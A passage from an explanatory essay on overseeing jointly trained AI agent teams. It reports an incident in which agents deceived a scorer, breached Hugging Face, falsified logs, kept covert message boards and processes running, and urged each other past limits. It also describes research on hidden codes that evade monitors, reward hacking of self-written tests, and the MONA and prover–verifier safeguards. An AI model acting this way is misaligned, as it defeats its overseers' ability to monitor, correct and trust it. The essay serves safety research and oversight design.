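OpenAI does not attribute the decline to a shared reward or to training with other agents. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* discusses another possible factor, a looped design that processes information repeatedly inside the model before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra's reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further. Astra therefore shows that supervisors can't count on reasoning staying readable from one model to the next, but it doesn't show that joint training makes reasoning less readable. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that a 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors had already called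 monitoring a model's reasoning valuable but "fragile".

Monitoring can still work well while models remain open about their plans. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitor's ability to detect that kind of behaviour using what it learned from the incident. Supervisors can also monitor what agents do, such as which files they open and which sites they contact, so they don't have to depend on the agents' own accounts.

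### Approving the parts and approving the whole

A company might have one agent that can read customer records but can't send anything outside the company, and another that can send emails but can't open the records. Each passes its own safety review. The first agent could still put a customer's details in a summary, and the second could email it to a supplier, without either exceeding its permissions. If such summaries get faster replies from suppliers, a shared reward for quick results will reinforce the leak.

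*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a set of safe agents is not necessarily safe as a group, even when one organisation controls them all. Agents can pass errors along, reinforce each other's mistakes or fail together because they run on similar models. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues make the same argument about security. Both works mainly analyse the risks, but the Hugging Face incident provides a practical example that testing one agent on its own could not have revealed. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

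Even ordinary reliability doesn't carry over from the parts to the whole. If each of 20 handovers succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the result, the whole run succeeds only 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the time. The real figure could be higher if later agents repair mistakes.

Joint training can also make an approval outdated, because a searcher that passed review with last month's planner may now receive requests that no reviewer tested. Each approval should therefore cover a specific combination of weights, instructions, tools and permissions, and expire when developers retrain any layer.

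Testing the parts is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and catches many faults before they can combine. Some limits on a part also hold whatever its partners learn. In the email example, ordinary software could block any message that contains a customer's details, regardless of how either agent was trained.

### Placing responsibility for a failure

When a jointly trained team fails, there may be no single faulty layer. Suppose the searcher was right 99% of the time during training, so the planner learned not to spend time checking its reports. Then a website changes its format and the searcher's accuracy drops to 80%. The searcher still copies what it finds, and the planner still does what training rewarded. More checking by the planner, a fix to the searcher, or training on unreliable websites would have prevented the errors.

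If one company built and trained the whole team of agents, it can't avoid responsibility by blaming one of them. Responsibility is harder to assign if separate suppliers provide the layers and another company trains them together. Each supplier can show that its agent worked before joint training, while the company that combined them can point to a weakness in one of the original models.

Investigators also need records that companies often don't publish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for companies to report the chain of events behind an incident and analyse its root causes, but the EU had not yet described how to do the analysis. Public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports and usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face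 incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. For a jointly trained team, this would require saved copies of every layer from different stages of training, along with the rewards each layer received.

Records can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents falsified the record of some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small tests that were easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts conflict unless they refer to different logs or runs.

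### Stepping in during a run

A person who supervises a single agent can read one transcript and stop one process. Delegation makes this harder because other agents keep following instructions after the supervisor has corrected the agent that gave them. Suppose someone notices that the planner has asked for the lengths of the rivers instead of their flows. Correcting the planner doesn't redirect the searchers already at work, and their reports on length may arrive after the new instructions. To stop the whole system reliably, the supervisor has to stop every agent, cancel every waiting message, and end any program the agents have left running.

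The Hugging Face agents showed how work can continue after a particular agent or channel is gone. Some set up programs that reported back to the others after their own runs had ended. OpenAI wiped the original message board on July 6 while dealing with an outage, without recognising its significance. Agents had created another by the evening of July 8, after the tests restarted.

The agents also worked too fast for people to follow, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or nearly 600 an hour. One agent hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task, but it continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, they should pause the work unless they can establish within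 another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The two steps could take an hour, ten times as long as the agents' deadline. OpenAI is developing tools to stop severe cases automatically.

Faster tools would not have solved the whole problem. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who responded to the July outage did not know about the board or understand its importance. OpenAI now plans clearer rules on when staff must escalate a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

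Training can make agents less willing to involve people. In an invented example, a team succeeds 80% of the time if it never asks for approval. When it asks, a supervisor stops a quarter of the runs. If stopped runs count as failures, the team's success rate falls to 60% and the shared reward discourages asking, even if the supervisor was right every time.

Using fewer agents makes supervision easier, often with only a modest loss of performance. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gained most when its developers went from one agent to ten, and that teams of 10 or 30 caught up with 100 agents when they had more time. It also reports Oxford researcher Toby Ord's estimate of how well teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents divide their work. In the standard economic model, speed grows with the number of agents raised to a power λ, which Ord puts between 0.5 and 0.7. At λ = 0.6, ten times as many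 agents finish a task 10⁰·⁶ ≈ 4 times as fast but do about 2.5 times as much work in total, so a supervisor has 2.5 times as much to review in a quarter of the time.

Delegation can also create good opportunities to step in, because software can hold the work at each handover until a person or an outside checker approves it. With a single agent, developers have to create these stopping points themselves by requiring approval before particular actions. Pausing at every handover would remove much of the speed that justified using a team of agents, so approval makes most sense before steps that are hard to reverse, such as sending money or publishing a document.

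### Whether the layers or the shared objective are to blame

Sceptics can fairly reply that a single agent has the same problems. A model that plans, acts and checks its own work uses the same weights for everything, and there may be no messages between those functions to read. The decline in Astra's monitorability also concerns one model's reasoning, not a team's messages. A jointly trained team may therefore be easier to oversee than a single agent that does the same work. But its layers are less independent than they would be if trained separately, so the fair comparison depends on which alternative developers would otherwise build.

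A good shared objective can also remove conflicts that separate rewards create. Reid and colleagues warn that agents with their own objectives can produce a poor result for the group even when one organisation manages them all. For example, a searcher rewarded for each source it finds might send the planner more than it can use. Under a shared reward for correct answers, the searcher would gain nothing from extra sources that made the answer worse.

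This benefit depends on the objective covering everything people care about. If it rewards only correct answers, no agent has a reason to refuse a harmful shortcut that produces them, and close cooperation makes the shortcut more effective. The Hugging Face agents were not training under a shared loss, but they shared the aim of deceiving the scorer. Of the 533 agents that were on the board before the attack and still active when it began, more than 90% soon joined in. Others refused, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

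## Restricting what the shared loss can shape

Developers who can't write an objective that covers everything they care about can still limit which parts of the system it adjusts. They can score the steps of the work instead of the result, stop the final reward from reaching earlier decisions, or leave some components out of training. Each measure gives up some of the gains from joint training.

### Rewarding steps instead of results

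Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, made the general case in 2022 under the slogan "supervise process, not outcomes". Training on outcomes changes a system in whatever way improves the final score, whereas training on process teaches each part its own job from human demonstrations or ratings. People trust the result of process training because they understand why those parts should produce it. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the James Webb Space Telescope as an example. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched earlier copies succeed.

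One of Ought's examples closely resembles the river team. In outcome-based training, developers adjust a whole question-answering network, including its search component, until the answers are right. In process-based training, they train one model to turn questions into searches, another to pick out relevant passages and another to summarise them, each on feedback about its own task. WebGPT, an early question-answering system that searched the web, falls in between because it had this divided design but learned its search queries from ratings of the final answers.

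Process supervision can work when results would arrive too late to learn from, such as the effects of a policy over thirty years. It also reduces the incentive to game the final score, because the system isn't trained on that score, and it keeps the parts meaningful. Ought's example of how parts can lose their meaning is MuZero, a game-playing system with three networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game develops. Training adjusts all three together to choose good moves, so that network need not represent anything a person would recognise. Ought expects the same of any system whose developers start with a sensible division of labour and then tune the parts to raise an overall score.

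Drexler (2019) reached a related position in *Reframing Superintelligence* while asking a different question, what very advanced AI would look like. He suggested that general intelligence could come from many services working together, rather than from the single rational, goal-pursuing agent that earlier studies had typically pictured. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The searcher would be a service if it answered one question, visited at most ten pages, took at most two minutes and then stopped.

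Joint training weakens some of these bounds but not others. Software can enforce the ten-page and two-minute limits whatever the searcher has learned. But if the planner's success also trains the searcher, the searcher's report can come to serve a longer plan while still looking like a bounded result. Drexler's proposal doesn't rule out outcome-based training within a service, which is why Ought places it between the two approaches.

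### The case against judging steps

Ought concedes that the history of machine learning favours training on outcomes. Early vision and language systems were structured, but end-to-end systems replaced them. Structured systems do much worse on standard benchmarks, and nobody knows how to make them competitive. Ought also accepts that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single measure.

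Restricting the shared loss doesn't always reduce performance much. In the translation chain described earlier, training only the second model gave about three quarters of the improvement. In mathematics, process supervision even improved performance. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a model trained on ratings of individual steps judged solutions much more reliably than one trained on final answers. OpenAI did not know how far this result would extend beyond mathematics, where people can usually tell whether a step is valid.

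In other settings, the people who judge the steps may be wrong. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a move that the AlphaGo program played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder and baffled top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer who scored each move would have taught the program to avoid it. Go has an exact final score, which showed that the move was good. When the final score is unreliable, a baffling step may be a discovery or an exploit, and the overseer may have no way to tell which. Judges can also approve bad steps, such as an answer that flatters them.

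Scoring the steps is not enough if the final reward still flows back to them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step gets credit for its own score plus a share of later rewards. The agent can then learn steps that look good to the judge but set up something the judge would reject.

### MONA: cutting off rewards from later steps

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose to remove that share. Their method is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, which *Thoughts on process-based supervision* treats as a newer name for the same idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise

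*r*(now) + γ·*r*(next step) + γ²·*r*(the step after) + …,

where γ is the discount factor. MONA maximises only

*r*ᴵ(now) + *r*ᴬ(now).

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that action A earns 0.2 now and 1.0 later, while action B earns 0.5 now and 0.6 later. Without discounting, ordinary training favors A by 1.2 to 1.1. The overseer sees why B helps and gives it an approval of 0.6, but can't see the point of A and gives it 0.1. MONA adds this approval to the immediate reward alone, so it favors B by 1.1 to 0.3. This prevents a hack if A earned its later reward by fooling the scorer, but loses a good idea if A was the equivalent of AlphaGo's move.

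The quality of the approval limits how well MONA can perform. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect approval would lead MONA to the best possible behaviour, and that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the reward the expert would later collect. Both proofs assume perfect optimisation. The researchers also show that MONA can't rule out hacks, because an agent may stumble into starting one whose first steps happen to look good in the short term.

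### An experiment with loan applications

One of their tests resembles a small layered system, although a single Gemini 1.5 Flash model performs both steps. The model first rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan from the rewritten text alone. A frozen monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always matched it.

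Both training methods produced models that satisfied the monitor, with average penalties below 0.002 out of a maximum of 1. But the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score dropped sharply, so the rewritten text must have carried the information. In one example, a Welsh and an English applicant each earned $61,468, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. The summary for the Welsh applicant, whom the data marked for acceptance, presented a very low debt-to-income ratio as a strength, while the summary for the otherwise identical English applicant presented very little disposable income as a concern.

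With MONA, the model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference. The first step had learned only from the monitor's penalty, so it received no reward for giving the second step a helpful hint. The results held over five training runs for each method.

The experiment shows that a code can develop in plain English and pass a monitor, but it doesn't show that pressure from the monitor created the code. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and ordinary training still produced hidden hints. They suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality from the start.

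A programming task gave a similar result over ten runs. The model wrote ten tests for a program and then the program itself. A judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem, and the model earned a reward when its program passed them. Ordinary training produced tests that all had the same correct output. If the program has to recognise isosceles triangles, for example, the model could test only isosceles triangles, and a program that always answers "True" would pass. Programs trained with MONA scored lower than those from ordinary training on the model's own tests, but higher on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they think this instruction affected how it learned.

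A version of MONA that failed may be the most useful result for designers of layered systems. Instead of relying on an overseer's judgement of the first step, this version had a frozen model take over after that step and make the loan decision, and used the result as the approval. The hidden hints returned, because the model being trained learned to put nationality into the tone of its first-step summary and the frozen model responded to the tone. A layer can therefore still learn to steer a frozen one if the final result is used to train it.

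### What would change in a layered team

Farquhar and colleagues tried one environment with separate agents, and the results were inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices, and the agents did explore this. In one scheme, an agent opened at 0.0001 to signal a high limit and at 0.01 to signal a low one. But the agents ended up bidding to their limits, as they did under MONA. They were also competitors with separate rewards, so the test provides little evidence about a planner and a searcher. The rest of this subsection is inference.

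In the river team, an overseer would score the planner's questions for likely usefulness before the searcher ran, then score each report, perhaps by comparing it with the pages it cites. Only the final answer would earn a reward for naming the right river. The searcher would gain nothing from always listing the larger river first, because its reward would no longer depend on the planner's success. Developers also wouldn't have to divide the final reward between the layers.

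However, the searcher would no longer find out from results that this planner misreads long reports. The pair could develop only the joint habits that the overseer recognised as useful, which would remove much of the reason for joint training. A person or a model would also have to score every message. The counterfactual credits described earlier couldn't replace this scoring, because they depend on outcomes and could bring back the hidden hints, as the frozen decision-maker did.

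One compromise is to let rewards flow back over a few steps. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in a grid world where an agent earns a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera then sees the block and ends the game. The agent performed better with a longer horizon, until it learned to obstruct the camera with one block and score twice. Developers of a layered team would have to find a safe horizon for their own task, and they might not always recognise the hack they were trying to avoid.

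In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to try better monitoring before MONA, which they did not recommend for the systems of the time because people could still detect and fix most hacks. After the Hugging Face attack eighteen months later, that advice seems to depend more on good monitoring than it did before, though the attack doesn't show that MONA would have helped.

### Training a solver against a weaker checker

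MONA limits how much a step's reward can depend on later outcomes. Prover–verifier games instead change what is rewarded, by training a strong model to write solutions that a weaker one can check. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The large model, called the prover, writes a solution, and the small one, called the verifier, estimates whether it is correct.

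Training ran in rounds, each with two stages:

1. The verifier learns to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
2. The prover then learns by reinforcement in two roles, chosen at random. In the "helpful" role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role incorrect ones that do.

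Both models restart from their original weights in the next round, and only the verifier's mixture of examples changes. The two never train on the same problems.

In the most successful version, the prover's reward compares the verifier's score with the average score for attempts at the same problem in the same role. A solution below the average earns −1. A solution 0.6 above the average earns the helpful prover +0.6 if it is correct and −0.6 if it is wrong, and the signs reverse for the sneaky prover. This reward puts being convincing ahead of being correct, and it worked better than one that put correctness first. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under the correctness-first reward, the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find mistakes.

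Kirchner and colleagues measured the effect on people by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover trained for correctness alone, the contractors became slower and less accurate, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. Under the game, the contractors became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and far more often correct. The sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot, but this finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

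The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this drop in accuracy a legibility tax. They suggest that a model might avoid some of it by reasoning in its own way and then writing a separate proof for the reader. In a layered system, this would mean leaving an agent's private reasoning alone and requiring only that its messages be easy to check.

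The method's main limit is that the verifier learns from known answers, which many tasks don't have. The models' relative sizes also matter. The game worked when the verifier had been trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computation used to train the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of such a similar model.

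A planner and a searcher could play a version of this game, with a small reader checking the searcher's reports against the pages. But Kirchner and colleagues did not test teams, and a report that the small reader can check may still omit what the planner needs.

### Blocking gradients and penalising odd language

Some measures need no new kind of training. When layers exchange vectors, developers can stop the gradient at the channel, as FeUdal Networks did to keep its goals meaningful. The sender then loses the receiver's detailed feedback and needs another signal to learn from. Stopping the gradient adds nothing when layers exchange text, because text already blocks it. In the loan experiment, the two steps communicated only in text and the shared reward still produced a code, which shows that blocking the gradient gives little protection by itself.

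For text, the usual restraint is a penalty for departing from the model's original language. Training maximises

reward − β × KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model's token probabilities and the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages gibberish, which the original model would hardly ever write. It is much weaker against a short code in ordinary words. Suppose the original searcher lists the larger river first half the time and the trained one always does. The divergence is log 2 ≈ 0.69, so with an invented β of 0.05 the code costs only 0.035. If it raises the team's average reward by more than that, the searcher comes out ahead, and every sentence it writes is still normal English.

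A larger β would stop the code but also slow every useful change. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this kind of distance is not directly connected to how dangerous a behaviour is or how hard it is to supervise. The right strength is also hard to set when nobody can detect the hack. The small penalty that Kirchner and colleagues applied throughout did not stop the prover trained for correctness from becoming unintelligible. Rewards for fluent English recovered much of the lost quality in the translation chain, so the measure is still worth having against large drift.

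### Keeping checkers and reasoning out of the reward

To keep a monitor out of training, developers have to both freeze its weights and keep its verdicts out of the reward. The monitor in the loan experiment had frozen weights, but its verdicts entered the reward and it missed the code. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria.

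Even if a checker's verdicts are never used for training, it gradually loses its independence when developers keep discarding versions of the team that fail its checks, since the version they finally keep may have learned to get past it. Selection erodes this independence much more slowly than training would, but developers who rely on the checker for a final decision should use it sparingly before then.

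OpenAI applies a similar rule to its models' private reasoning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, sets out early guidelines for the evidence developers should have before they continue a large reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how companies use the models afterwards.

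The rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that, against company policy, graders had seen the chains of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in its outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Small amounts of such grading may therefore do little damage, but these findings do not show that the rule is unnecessary.

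In a layered system, the rule doesn't protect the messages between agents. Process supervision requires someone to judge the steps, but it can still follow the rule if graders score only what an agent does and what it sends to others. Such a grader will sometimes reward a sound report that the searcher reached by bad reasoning.

Precautions like these also take time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training slow its model releases, but it doesn't say how much of the delay, if any, comes from hiding reasoning.

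The measures address different risks, and researchers have tested few of them on teams with a planner and separate lower agents.

| Measure | Risk it addresses | Cost | Tests on layered systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward steps instead of results | Parts lose their roles; agents game the final score | A judge for every step, and often worse results | Mostly argument; the result in mathematics concerns judging a single model's solutions |
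| Bounded services | An agent pursues open-ended goals | Less freedom to plan across tasks | Conceptual proposal |
| MONA | Hacks and codes that need several steps | Good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand | Two-step tasks with one model in both parts; one inconclusive test with competing agents |
| Prover–verifier game | Work that people can't check | Lower accuracy, several rounds of training and a need for known answers | One prover and one small verifier, on school mathematics |
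| Block the gradient at the channel | Vector messages lose their meaning | The sender loses detailed feedback | A two-layer game player, in a comparison that changed two things at once |
| Penalise unusual language | Messages drift away from ordinary wording | Slower learning; short codes survive | Rewards for fluency in a chain of two small translation models |
| Keep the checker's weights and verdicts out of training | The checker becomes lenient, or agents learn its blind spots | The checker can't improve the work and may become outdated | Related tests on models that both solve and judge, and on the two-step loan task |
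| Hide reasoning from graders | Agents write their reasoning to please the grader | Bad reasoning behind a good result goes unpunished | OpenAI's analysis of individual models; messages between agents remain exposed |
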